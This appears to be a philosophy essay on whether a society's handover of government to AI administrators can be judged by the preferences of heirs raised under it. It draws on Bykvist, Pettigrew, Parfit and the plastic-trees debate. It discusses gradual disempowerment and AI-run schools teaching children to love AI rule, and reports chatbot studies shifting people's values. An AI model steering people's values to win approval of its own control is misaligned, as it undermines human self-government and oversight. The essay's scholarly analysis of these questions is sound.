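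The title claims more than the experiment shows. Participants rated the same cases they had discussed, so they may have changed their minds about nepotism while valuing fairness as much as before. Only 47 returned after two weeks. The chatbot also argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low, which pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move on a second attempt anyway. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out this explanation, but a larger study should test it again.

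In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to give advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each one, participants completed part of a standard questionnaire on values. For the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. A fourth group only read a fixed text written by AI.

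People who had talked to any of the three systems gave more weight to their own interests, and less to their obligations to others, than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mostly because they cared more about personal success and status. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI. The whole session usually took about half an hour.

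A neutral conversation can briefly change which values people act on, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Systems from three competing companies moved people in the same direction. If most people consulted systems with the same slight bias every day, the effects might accumulate, or people might return to their usual values each time.

Research on AI writing help does not settle this either. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate and afterwards reported opinions closer to that side. Most did not realise this had happened, and warning them did not prevent it. But these experiments measured opinions on particular issues, not values.

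Researchers have shown that AI can change people's opinions, though most of the change fades within months. They have also shown that a few weeks of personal conversation with AI can change whom people prefer to confide in. They have not shown that AI can lastingly change a basic want, and none of these studies measured whether people want humans to direct their societies.

That may be because nothing has changed, or because the studies were too short. People's basic values usually change over years, and ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with such systems. A proper test would follow children who use AI every day and similar children who do not. It would have to start soon, because it may become hard to find enough children for the comparison group.

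## Should each generation be judged by its own preferences?

Children who grow up with AI may want different things than their grandparents did. One natural response is to let each generation judge its own time by its own preferences, so earlier generations' preferences would not count in judging how well later societies are doing. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022) defends a version of this idea for a single person whose wants change with age.

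### Youth and old age

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. While young, he prefers his adventures to the quiet life he expects later, but when he is old he prefers the quiet. It is hard to say which period was better for him.

One answer is that his youth was better from the young man's point of view and his old age was better from the old man's. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, similarly argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. Bykvist objects that if we accept such answers, we can no longer say whether the man's life got better or worse.

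He sets out the problem in a grid he calls an attitude matrix. Each row shows when the man holds an attitude, and each column shows which period it is about. A positive number means the man favours the period, a negative number means he dislikes it, and zero means he is indifferent.

| | Attitude to his youth | Attitude to his old age |
|---|---|---|
| Held in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Held in old age | 1 | 2 |

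Bykvist's principle, diagonalism, judges each period of a person's life by the person's attitude to it while living it. These attitudes lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The young man favours his youth with a strength of 4 and the old man favours his old age with a strength of 2, so both periods were good for him and his youth was better. His attitude to either period at the other age does not affect how good it was for him.

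The principle gives the same verdict whatever the man's age when he asks. It also fits the idea that a period of your life can be good for you only if it engages you as you live it. Having looked forward to a year does not make it a good one if it fails to engage you when it comes.

Diagonalism has a further advantage when people cannot understand each other's lives. A small child has no view about her life at forty, and at forty she may have forgotten what it was like to be small. We can still compare the two periods if we know how she felt about each at the time. Founders who have never lived under competent AI direction, and heirs who have lived under nothing else, are in a similar position. The founders' ignorance of the heirs' lives would not matter, because diagonalism would judge those lives by the heirs' own preferences.

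### Wants that reach into another period

Diagonalism can overrule a preference that someone holds at every stage of her life. In an everyday version of one of Bykvist's abstract cases, a girl dislikes her childhood (−2) and dislikes the prospect of adulthood even more (−4). As an adult, she likes her life (2) but looks back on her childhood even more fondly (4). She prefers childhood at both times, yet diagonalism implies that adulthood was better for her. Bykvist accepts this because she disliked her childhood while living it and likes her adult life now.

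He also shows that the obvious alternative can produce a circular ranking. Suppose one period of life is better than another whenever the person prefers it during both. With three periods and certain preferences, youth is then better than middle age, middle age better than old age, and old age better than youth.

If the woman cares about a period of her life only on condition that she liked it at the time, she will stop favouring her childhood once she remembers how she felt then. Bykvist points out that ideals do not depend on such a condition. For example, he wants to be honest in later life even if by then he has become a liar who hates honesty. The founders have an ideal of this kind, because they want people to direct their own societies even if those people no longer care about doing so.

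Bykvist still gives such wants some weight. He describes a writer who finishes his greatest work and falls into a coma just before it is published. The writer wanted it published, so it seems wrong to say that publication does nothing for him, but it would also be odd to say that he is doing well while he is unconscious. Bykvist argues that the satisfied wish makes the writer's life better as a whole without making any particular time in it better. He thinks only the satisfaction version of the preference view can give this answer, because the satisfaction involves both the time of the wish and the time of publication. On the object version, the good thing is the publication itself, which happens during the coma.

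He leaves open how much these wishes should count compared with what people feel about their lives at the time. It might depend on how long someone held the wish, how she came to have it, or how psychologically similar she still is to the person who formed it.

Three years later, *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno 2025), a reply in the same journal, questioned the principle itself. Moreno thinks Bykvist treats two separate questions as one. She imagines a woman who owns a watch and a ring all her life. In her youth she values the watch at 10 and the ring at −5, and in old age she values them at −3 and 7. To find out how well her possessions suit her in her youth, we should add her values for both items at that age, which gives 5. To find out how good the watch is for her over her life, we should add its values in youth and old age, which gives 7.

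A period of life is harder to think about because the woman has wants during it and also has wants about it. Moreno therefore uses the rows to measure how well off someone is during a period and the columns to measure how good the period is for her, and neither calculation uses only the diagonal.

Moreno attributes the appeal of diagonalism to a misunderstanding. A young man who loves grapes may know that he will dislike them when he is old. If we ask what he thinks of eating grapes in old age, he may answer favourably, but he only means that he would enjoy some now. He doesn't care whether the old man eats any. When neither the young man nor the old man cares what happens in the other's time, nothing off the diagonal matters. But if the young man does care about what happens later, Moreno sees no reason to leave that want out when we ask how well his wants are satisfied.

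One of Bykvist's cases seems to count against adding up columns. Someone dislikes both halves of her life when she is young (−2 and −4) and likes both when she is old (2 and 4). Each column adds up to zero, so the two halves count as equally good, although her life has surely improved. Moreno can fairly reply that she is better off in the second half, since the rows add up to −6 and 6, but this leaves us with two measures that may conflict. Moreno thinks the right one depends on the decision, so we should use the rows if we want to comfort a friend when she is worst off, and the columns to decide whether to add another period to someone's life.

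The founders would hate living under AI administrators themselves, but unlike the young man with the grapes, they also care about how their descendants' societies are run. If Moreno is right, the argument for diagonalism is weakest in this sort of case.

### From one life to many generations

Bykvist and Moreno write about single lives. Applying diagonalism to a society, with generations in place of the periods of a life, extends the theory and needs separate support.

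In the invented figures from the start, heirs raised under AI direction rate it at 8, while heirs raised under human direction rate human direction at 7. The founders' attitude to the heirs' time is off the diagonal, so it does not count. Under diagonalism, AI direction is therefore better by one point, because AI-run institutions would raise people who like their institutions slightly more. That is the change the founders wanted to prevent.

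If the 8 had been a 6, the principle would have favoured human direction. But whatever the figures are, anyone who shapes what the next generation wants can raise them. AI-run schools could turn the 8 into a 10 by teaching children to love AI direction more. Human-run schools could try to do the same for self-government, and the principle would then favour the future with the more effective schools.

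A founder could accept diagonalism and still dispute the 8. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are equally autonomous, rational and informed, because he wants to study the effect of time alone. His principle requires us to judge the heirs' time by the heirs' wants, but not to count those wants in full if somebody has secretly steered them.

The best argument for diagonalism also concerns what is good *for* people, not which outcomes are good. A society plausibly cannot be good for the heirs if it does not engage them, but it is much less plausible that an outcome can be good only if it engages someone living at the time. A preference theorist could therefore use diagonalism to judge how well off the heirs are and still count what the founders wanted when judging the whole outcome.

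Bykvist's treatment of whole lives suggests a way to do this. The writer's wish for his book counted towards his life as a whole, so the founders' wish might count towards the history of their society as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because nobody lives through a society's whole history the way the writer lives through his own life. Anyone who accepts the comparison must still decide how much an earlier generation's wishes count.

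Generations also overlap, unlike youth and old age. Suppose that in the first decades after the handover, half the population are founders and half are heirs. Their average attitude to their own time would be 5 under AI direction, compared with 7.5 if people had stayed in charge. Once the founders have died, the average would be 8 under AI direction, compared with 7 if people had stayed in charge. On these figures, the handover makes things worse at first, but three more periods of the same length would make up for the loss. Under diagonalism, the best handover would be slow enough that few people who minded it lived to see it finished, and gradual disempowerment might happen at about that speed.

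### When the choice creates the preference

The 8 and the 7 belong to two groups of heirs, only one of which will ever exist. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses a similar problem in a single life. Suppose you are deciding whether to marry, and you know that you will prefer whichever option you didn't choose.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains how this could happen. Getting married would raise your standards for marriage so much that your own marriage would disappoint you. If you stayed single, you would keep your lower standards and think you would have been happy married. The table uses his numbers for a case with this pattern.

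| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay unmarried | 8 | 6 |

He also describes the opposite case. A philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and she will come to prefer whichever career she chooses. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, gave these two kinds of choice the names philosophers now use. The marriage decision is self-frustrating because you will disagree with whatever you decide, while the philosopher's is self-reinforcing because she will agree with whatever she decides.

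The choice between human and AI direction is self-reinforcing too. Suppose the founders try to be fair by promising to do whatever the people affected will endorse. If they hand government to AI systems, their heirs will endorse the handover, and if they refuse, a different set of heirs will endorse the refusal. The founders keep their promise either way, so it rules out neither option, whereas in the marriage case the same promise would rule out both.

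Bykvist adds that you cannot use such a rule to decide. Whether philosophy is the better life for you would depend on whether you are going to choose it, so you would have to know your decision before applying the rule, and by then you would have nothing left to deliberate about.

Asking people afterwards has the same weakness. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, say that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge it to be. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein point out that a nudge may lead someone into an experience that changes her values. Pettigrew explains that she may then approve of the nudge only because it changed her values. The heirs' approval of the handover could be doubted for the same reason.

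Bykvist's own solution is again to look only at the diagonal, ignoring how you would feel in each life about the other. This leaves two values to compare: how you would feel about being married if you were married (−2), and how you would feel about being single if you were single (6). On this view, you should stay single. You will think marriage would have been even better, but you will like the life you have, whereas if you had married, you would dislike being married.

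This favors AI direction by 8 to 7, whereas the founders' promise did not settle the choice. But it requires comparing how strongly two different groups of people feel. Bykvist replies that we compare feelings all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. The comparison is easy when one life is welcome and the other is not, as in the marriage case, but much harder when both sets of heirs are content and their scores differ by only one point.

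Dennis McKerlie broadly agrees with Bykvist. In *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007), he accepts that if a choice will create one of two possible future selves, you should create the one who will be better off. But he suspects that Bykvist gives too little weight to people's preferences between lives when these conflict with how much they like the life they have. Bykvist discusses McKerlie's example of a man who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. The regret seems to make his life worse. Bykvist agrees, but thinks we already count the regret if we ask how the man feels about his life as a whole.

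Contented heirs have no regrets of this kind, so this disagreement makes no difference to the founders. The founders need a theory that counts other people's wants as well as those of the people who live with the result.

### A weighted sum of selves

McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, describes three common views about decisions whose effects arrive after your values have changed. You might go by the values you have now, those you will have then, or both. Richard Pettigrew defends a version of the last view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he cared about. He compares a person to a group of her past, present and future selves, with her present self deciding on the group's behalf.

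The value of an option *a* is then

V(a) = Σ P(s if a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)].

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and P(s if a) is how likely the present self thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*. U₁(s) is how much the first self values *s*, U₂(s) is how much the second self values it, and so on, using the values each self has if *s* comes about. The weights α₁ to αₙ show how much each self counts. They add up to 1 and can differ between outcomes. For each outcome, we take the weighted average of U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) and multiply it by P(s if a). We then add up the results.

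The formula uses only the present self's beliefs but every self's values. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want to know the truth about the world, so none of them can complain if the present self uses the best evidence she has, though they could complain if she considered only her own values.

One of his examples resembles the founders' choice. Aneri has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. Conservation suits her better now because she values her independence. But police work would teach her to value conformity, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose she values conservation at 7 now and would still value it at 7 if she chose it. She values police work at 3 now but would come to value it at 8. If she considers only how she will feel in the job, she should join the police. If she gives her present and future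 selves equal weight, she should choose conservation, which averages 7 to police work's 5.5.

The founders can make the same calculation, treating generations as Pettigrew treats selves. With one generation of heirs and equal weights, human direction scores 7.5 and AI direction 5. Human direction scores higher whenever the founders have more than a seventh of the total weight. If the founders have no weight, the calculation reduces to diagonalism, and AI direction wins by 8 to 7.

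Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist that later regret or approval does not by itself show whether a choice was right. He imagines choosing between two menus, each of which starts with a pill. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you then get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, and you then get the ice cream. You would prefer the ice cream either way, but you should take the first menu because only then will you enjoy your dessert.

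But he thinks your present preference matters as well. Suppose you are choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, and you know you will be equally glad to have read whichever you pick. If you would rather read the romance now, you should. The two sets of heirs are almost as evenly matched, so giving the founders' preference even a little weight can decide between them.

The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, even when the facts and the person's feelings are the same. Pettigrew shows this with a hypothetical girl called Sophie, whom he might adopt and who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His feelings about each possibility would shift as he got to know her. If he treats "becoming Sophie's parent" as a single outcome, adopting her scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. If he treats the introverted and the extroverted Sophie as separate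 outcomes, adopting her scores 0, and he should not do it.

He responds that we should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. This is hard even for one person, who can at least ask other parents what changed for them. It is harder for the founders, who would have to foresee everything that might matter to people raised under institutions that do not exist yet.

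Deciding how much weight to give each self is a bigger problem. Pettigrew looks for rules for setting the weights and finds very few, and he thinks those few are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. He doesn't think we have to weight all our selves equally, because a person who did so might feel alienated from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves that share more with us, such as memories, beliefs or values.

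Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities when he retires. Fernando would like this, but he knows that by then he will want his children to have the money. If he signs up now, he cannot change his mind later. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his retired self has such different values that it deserves less weight. If the retired Fernando would care even more about keeping the money, his values would be even further from his present ones, and he would count for less.

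The founders might like this way of setting the weights because it would reduce the advantage of institutions that train children to love them. Heirs with an attitude of 10 would count for less than heirs with an attitude of 8. But the founders would also discount the heirs just for disagreeing with them, and the heirs could discount the founders for the same reason. Fernando binds himself when he signs, but founders who write human direction permanently into a constitution would bind other people.

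## Do the preferences of earlier generations still count?

Founders who write human direction into a constitution will eventually all be dead. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether a preference utilitarian should treat past-for-now preferences like theirs, meaning past preferences about the present, on a par with the preferences of living people. The stronger preference would then win, regardless of when it was held. The possible answers are never, always and sometimes, and he finds serious problems with each.

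### Can a dead person's wish still come true?

The simplest reason for ignoring the preferences of the dead is that nobody can satisfy a preference that no longer exists. The argument treats satisfaction as a relation between a preference and its object, and a relation needs both to exist. If the past no longer exists, neither does the founders' preference, so today's elections cannot satisfy it.

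Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this argument. He takes the usual account of satisfaction from the philosopher Richard Brandt, and on that account a founder who wanted her city to hold an election a century later gets what she wanted if the city holds one. The argument would also make it pointless to want anything about a time when one will no longer care. Yet someone can want now to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then she will be too selfish to want to. We also know what it would be to carry out a deathbed wish.

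One could accept that the wishes of the dead can come true and still deny that this does any good. The theory of value that best supports this view counts only the pleasure people feel on getting what they want, which the dead do not feel. But that theory also gives no value to the fulfilment of a living father's wish that his daughters be happy, apart from any pleasure he gets from learning that they are. And if pleasure is what matters, it is hard to see why only the pleasure of getting what one wanted should count, yet a theory that counted every pleasure would no longer be a preference theory.

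### Hare's exclusion

The British philosopher R. M. Hare, who defended preference utilitarianism, left out a much wider class of preferences in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's theory, illustrates this with a smoker. He wants a cigarette now, which is a now-for-now preference. In an hour he will want another, which will be a then-for-then preference. If he wishes now that he will have the willpower to refuse the later cigarette, he has a now-for-then preference. Hare's "requirement of prudence" is to maximise the satisfaction of now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, so the smoker's wish to resist carries no weight against his later craving.

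Hare meant this as a simplifying assumption. It let him avoid awkward questions about whether a preference should count for more the longer it lasts, such as Brandt's question of whether a sadistic wish that lasts an angry hour should count only 1/720 as much as one that lasts a month. He later said more than once that he could do without the assumption. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, says that the requirement can easily look ad hoc.

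The philosopher Ingmar Persson objected that a later preference may rest on a poorer grasp of the facts, in which case deferring to it would be imprudent. Hare could reply that he already excludes confused preferences as irrational. But he counts a preference as rational if it would survive exposure to facts and logic, and *Logic Fact and representation* points out that the same preference might fail this test in me today and pass it in my future self. Likewise, a preference for AI rule might fail the test in the founders but pass it in their heirs.

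The requirement excludes more of the founders' preferences than a rule against counting the dead would. A living founder's wish about how her great-grandchildren's society is run is already a now-for-then preference, so it has no weight even when she votes on the handover. She could object to AI administrators running her city during her lifetime, but for every later period only the preferences of people living then would count. Excluding her hope that her descendants will be comfortable makes little difference, because they will want to be comfortable too. If they grow up under AI direction, however, they will not share her hope that they will govern themselves, so no preference that counts will support self-government. The comparison between the two sets of heirs is then 8 to 7 in favour of AI direction, as it was under diagonalism.

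Hajdin tries to justify excluding preferences about things the holder will never experience. Hare asks us to judge an action by imagining ourselves in the position of each person it affects. A founder who will never learn whether her descendants vote has the same experience either way, so imagining ourselves in her position gives us no reason to favour either outcome. *Logic Fact and representation* replies that frustration people feel is certainly relevant, but it doesn't follow that frustration they don't feel is irrelevant. This seems right, and anyone who rejects the experience machine already accepts it.

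Hajdin also notes that one could argue that genuine preferences of this kind are rare, because people who seem to have them often want an experience for themselves. For example, someone who objects to homosexuality even when it is practiced in private may really want to live in a kind of society that he thinks it threatens. Some founders may likewise mainly want to go on living among voters, but the argument does not apply to those who want elections to continue long after they are dead.

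### Tom's sister and the house

Suppose, then, that we always count past preferences as much as present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a man, Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and is indifferent about selling it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but has recently come to favor one, though less strongly. If her old preference has a strength of 9 and her new one a strength of 4, then on this view Tom should keep the house. He would be frustrating what his living sister wants now for the sake of a preference she has given up.

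Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that most people would find this hard to accept. Tom may have other reasons for his choice. He may think it paternalistic to hold his sister to her old view, or feel that he owes her something now that he did not owe her then. But a utilitarian should also be able to say how much satisfying the old preference is worth in itself, and it seems wrong to say that it is worth more than satisfying the new one.

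Much of the discomfort arises because the sister would feel the frustration. Rønnow-Rasmussen is less sure what to say when the present preference, too, is for something its holder will not experience. If the sister lived abroad and would never hear whether the house was sold, the older preference would be harder to dismiss. The heirs' case is different because they would notice being made to hold elections.

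In a more fantastic case, we must choose which of two worlds will continue to exist. One contains living beings who want pleasant experiences and have them. In the other, everyone has died, but the world is as the dead wanted it to be, perhaps with their forests and monuments still standing. If only the strength of preferences matters and the dead wanted these things badly enough, we should keep the empty world. Fehige's antifrustrationism also ranks an empty world highly, but because it contains no frustrated preferences rather than because it satisfies the preferences of the dead.

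Both cases are good evidence against treating all past preferences equally. The empty world is weaker evidence against counting the founders' preferences, because they want living people to govern themselves, and a world without people would not satisfy that preference. Tom's case is closer to theirs, except that his sister withdrew her own objection.

Many people would say that we respect the wishes of the dead for practical reasons. One contributor to *what we owe the past*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, argues that societies probably function more smoothly if people can expect others to give some weight to their wishes after they die. This is a good reason to honour wills. It is a weaker reason to respect the founders' wishes, because the heirs would have to keep up the practice for their own benefit, and heirs with few wishes about the distant future would gain little from it.

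### Wishes that lapse and wishes that do not

The remaining possibility is to count only some past preferences, which requires a way to choose them. Parfit pointed out that we want some things only on the condition that we still want them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if she still feels like it then, so if she doesn't, she has no desire left to satisfy. He thought this was true of many desires that we expect to enjoy satisfying.

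Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that people have many desires with a condition as complicated as "only if I still want it then". Perhaps the old desire often survives but is weaker than a new one. The condition also cannot apply to everything people want. Someone might want Venice to survive her, for example, but if she expects death to be the end, she cannot want this only on condition that she still wants it then.

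Bykvist says that ideals have no such condition either, but some founders may not hold self-direction as an ideal. These founders might say, if they heard that their descendants would not care about elections, that the descendants should live as they please. Their preference would then no longer count. Other founders would say that they had hoped to prevent this indifference.

Parfit drew a further distinction among desires that do not depend on their own persistence. Suppose he has spent fifty years wanting to save Venice and paying into a fund for it. Then his taste in architecture changes and he stops caring about the city. He can plausibly ignore his old desire, because it rested on a judgement he now rejects about what was worth saving.

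Parfit had also once wanted, more than anything, to be a poet. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. If all past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems in middle age, even though he no longer wants to at all. He expected most people to find this hard to believe. But since he never rejected the value of poetry, anyone who ignores the old desire has to say that it matters *when* a person has a desire.

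Unlike the man who lost his taste for Venice and the man who drifted away from poetry, the founders wanted human self-direction until they died, and people with other wants replaced them. Parfit considers the reply that death is different because a dying person's desires become past without any change of mind, so we should not ignore them when we think about that person's interests. This reply strengthens the founders' case, because the best reason for dropping a past preference is that the person who held it has taken it back. The heirs cannot take back the founders' preference for them, just as Tom could not have withdrawn his sister's objection for her.

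But the poet's case shows that a desire can lose its force without anyone taking it back. A natural explanation is that the man who would have to write the poems no longer wants to. After a handover, the heirs are in his position, since they would have to vote and sit on the committees. Before the handover, nobody is in that position, and if people stay in charge, the next generation will mostly be glad to take its turn. The founders' preference therefore has a stronger claim while the choice is open than it has against people who have already grown up under AI institutions.

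### Counting a wish without letting it rule

Pettigrew opposes the view that past values never count. Brandt, by contrast, thought it would be strange for a person to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. The best-known counterexample to Brandt's position is a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Many people think he should not call one, which seems to give weight to his past values. Pettigrew doubts that it does, because he thinks the dying man still holds his atheist values and is merely tempted to act against them. His present values are then enough to explain why he should not call a priest. A woman who had truly converted a few days before a fatal accident would have no reason to reproach herself for calling one.

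Pettigrew's better counterexample concerns Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school. Later her grandmother gave up painting time and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni is deciding whether to go to university and leans slightly against it, but she goes because her grandmother would have wanted her to. Pettigrew thinks this is a sound reason. He holds that we can benefit the dead, even though they feel nothing, by bringing about something they valued throughout their lives, if it was permissible for them to value it.

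Heirs who owe their prosperity to the founders' work might reason as Roshni does. But Roshni was almost undecided, so her grandmother's wish was enough to settle her choice. Heirs raised under AI direction rate it at 8 and human direction at 3, and a consideration that can settle a close decision may be far too weak to overcome that gap.

Rønnow-Rasmussen considers a rule that counts past preferences only when satisfying them does not frustrate a living person's preferences. Tom could then sell the house. The heirs would keep the old parliament building open if nobody minded, but would not have to sit in it. His objection relies on G. E. Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature. If satisfying the founders' preferences has intrinsic value, it cannot lose that value because somebody else wants something different. A preference theorist could reject Moore's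 view, but would still have to explain why the faintest preference of a living person should override the strongest preference of a dead one.

The solution Rønnow-Rasmussen finds most promising is that satisfying different preferences produces different kinds of value. Satisfying a preference for elections would produce a different kind of value from satisfying a preference about a house. We could then judge each preference on its merits, and might decide that a wish for self-direction keeps its value after the people who held it have died, while a wish about a house does not.

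This abandons utilitarianism, which requires a single kind of value so that the consequences of each act can be added up and compared. Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts that and concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious unsolved problem. His solution also creates a difficulty for the founders. If the strength of a wish no longer decides how much it counts, something about self-direction must explain why this particular wish still counts after its holders die. It is then hard to avoid thinking that self-direction matters whether or not people want it.

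### A rule without a bias against the past

Bykvist is more hopeful. In a 2003 essay on the moral relevance of past preferences, he argues that preference utilitarians can avoid absurd results without excluding preferences merely because they are past. He adds that anyone who thinks happiness consists partly in achieving one's lifetime ambitions also has to say what happens when a person forms new ones. In his thesis, *Changing preferences*, he objects to excluding preferences because of when they are held, on the same grounds that he objects to excluding those that depend on the agent's choice.

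If he is right, any reason for disqualifying a past preference must be one that could also apply to a present or future preference. Diagonalism passes this test because it ignores both the founders' opinion of the heirs' time and the heirs' opinion of the founders' time. A rule that ignored the founders simply because they were dead would fail.

Neutrality about time does not give the founders priority, however. If it is wrong to discount people's preferences because of when they live, that applies to the heirs as well as the founders, and there may be many generations of heirs.

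### How long would equal weight protect the founders?

In the invented figures from the start, human direction scores 8 with the founders and 7 with heirs raised under it, and AI direction scores 2 and 8. Suppose every generation counts equally and there are *n* generations of heirs. The totals are then

human direction = 8 + 7n

AI direction = 2 + 8n.

Human direction leads by 6 − n. The founders give it a lead of 6 points, and each generation of heirs takes away 1.

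| Generations of heirs | Human direction | AI direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 29 | 26 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 57 | 58 |
| 20 | 148 | 162 |

The two futures tie after six generations, or 150 years if each generation lasts twenty-five years. Giving past generations equal weight therefore delays the point at which AI direction comes out ahead, but does not prevent it. Averaging across generations instead of adding gives the same result, because both totals are divided by the same number of generations.

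Several of the assumptions affect only how long the delay lasts. The sum uses generations of equal size. If each generation of heirs were twice as large as the founders', the tie would come after three generations of heirs. If AI-run schools raised the heirs' 8 to a 10, it would come after two. If three generations of founders had felt the same way, it would come after eighteen. One could add even earlier generations, but many of them wanted kings or priests to rule their descendants, and few founders would want those wishes to count.

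If the heirs' one-point advantage disappeared and both sets of heirs were equally satisfied, the founders' preference would decide the matter permanently. A defender of the founders might therefore argue that the 8 is too high, because AI-run institutions produced the preference it measures. But this argument discounts the heirs' preferences because of their origin, which equal weight does not allow.

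She might also object that the sum counts the founders' preference only once, when perhaps it should count again in every later period, since they want people to be in charge in all of them. Human direction would then beat AI direction by 15 to 10 in every generation, and the heirs would never catch up. But every other generation's wishes should then count again in later periods too. If each generation cares about its successors' time as much as its own, human direction leads by 5 points in the first generation's time, by 4 in the second's, and so on, until it falls behind in the seventh's. The running totals are equal after eleven generations, so the founders gain 125 years.

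Discounting the future would protect the founders' wishes for longer. If each generation counted for no more than six-sevenths as much as the one before, AI direction would never overtake self-direction. With twenty-five years to a generation, that is a discount of only about 0.6 per cent a year. But the founders would be giving later people's wishes less weight because of when those people live, while asking later people not to do the same to theirs.

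The most effective objection is that satisfied preferences add no value at all. On Fehige's view, contented heirs contribute nothing to either total. If past preferences also count, the founders' frustrated wish is the only thing left to weigh, and it favours human direction however many generations of heirs there are. That holds only if nobody is frustrated under human direction. Disappointment over elections would add up over the generations, while the founders' wish would count only once.

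## Are later generations wronged if they are content?

The founders' own wishes are one reason to regret the heirs' world. Another possible reason is that the founders wronged the heirs by leaving it to them. But the heirs are content, so it is hard to say how they were wronged. Environmental thinkers faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, in an argument about plastic trees.

### Plastic trees

In 1972, officials in Los Angeles County decided to put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs down the middle of a boulevard because construction had left too little soil for real ones. Vandals tore some of them down. Martin Krieger, who wrote about environmental policy, argued in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973) that there is "very little wrong" with such trees.

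Krieger thought people value wild places because society has taught them to, partly through advertising. Society could therefore teach them to value places that cost less to provide. Even Niagara Falls, which visitors think of as natural, depends on a lot of engineering. Cheap substitutes could also reach more people, which mattered to him as a question of social justice. A defender of AI-run institutions could similarly argue that people learned at school to love elections and could learn to love something that works better. But Krieger was uneasy about his conclusion and admitted that manipulating people's preferences tends to lead to "systems that make no sense".

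Laurence Tribe, a law professor, replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, first published in 1974. He granted that plastic trees are acceptable if policy should only satisfy people's wants. If "education" left nobody with a want that real trees would serve better, an official who cared only about wants would have nothing more to investigate. Tribe rejected that view of policy. He held that a free person chooses what to want and needs principles outside her wants to guide the choice. He also argued that large decisions about the environment change what people value, so a planner who tries only to serve existing values will alter them by his own decisions.

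Tribe also thought that arguing only about wants can weaken other values. Someone trying to save a wilderness from strip mining may feel a duty to the animals there. To win her case, she has to talk about the pleasure that hikers will lose, which her opponents can then compare with the price of coal. After enough of these arguments, she may no longer feel the duty. Founders who defend self-direction as something they merely happen to want run the same risk. But Tribe also warned that calling plastic trees bad simply because they are unnatural would make the existing order sacred, along with its injustices. Founders would make the same mistake if they objected to AI direction only because no earlier society had lived under it.

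Sagoff (1974), in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, also wanted to keep real trees, but he thought Tribe had not refuted the utilitarians. He pointed out that utilitarians deny that there are any duties beyond serving wants, so they do not distort duties to nature.

Sagoff's own argument can start with letters from someone you love. If you throw them out without a second thought, you either no longer value the kindness they express or no longer see it in them. He argued that Americans had made wild places their model of freedom, and that if they changed the model, they would mean something else by "freedom". Elections might be a similar model for the founders, and heirs who call themselves free might only mean that nobody bothers them with decisions.

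An advertiser could reply that a ski lodge or a breakfast cereal can symbolize freedom just as well as a forest can. Sagoff answers that a nation's symbols come from its history and art, not its advertising. But his own account shows how much the meaning of those symbols can change. The early Puritans saw the American forest as a devil's den, and by the nineteenth century many Americans saw it as a paradise. If that change was legitimate, a change in how people feel about elections could be legitimate too.

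### Barry's search for a standard

The political philosopher Brian Barry returned to the plastic trees in the 1990s. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1999), he asks what each generation should pass on undiminished to the next. Danielle Zwarthoed goes through his answers one by one in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* (2016).

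Barry argues that leaving later generations able to satisfy their wants is not enough, because people might learn to enjoy walking on artificial grass while electronic birds sing overhead. He thinks that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" who did not miss the real thing. He also rejects leaving future people the chance of a good life as we conceive it, because we disagree about what a good life is, and he thinks it would be presumptuous and unfair to choose for people who can form their own ideas. He therefore settles on giving them the chance to live well by their own standards, which means leaving their options open.

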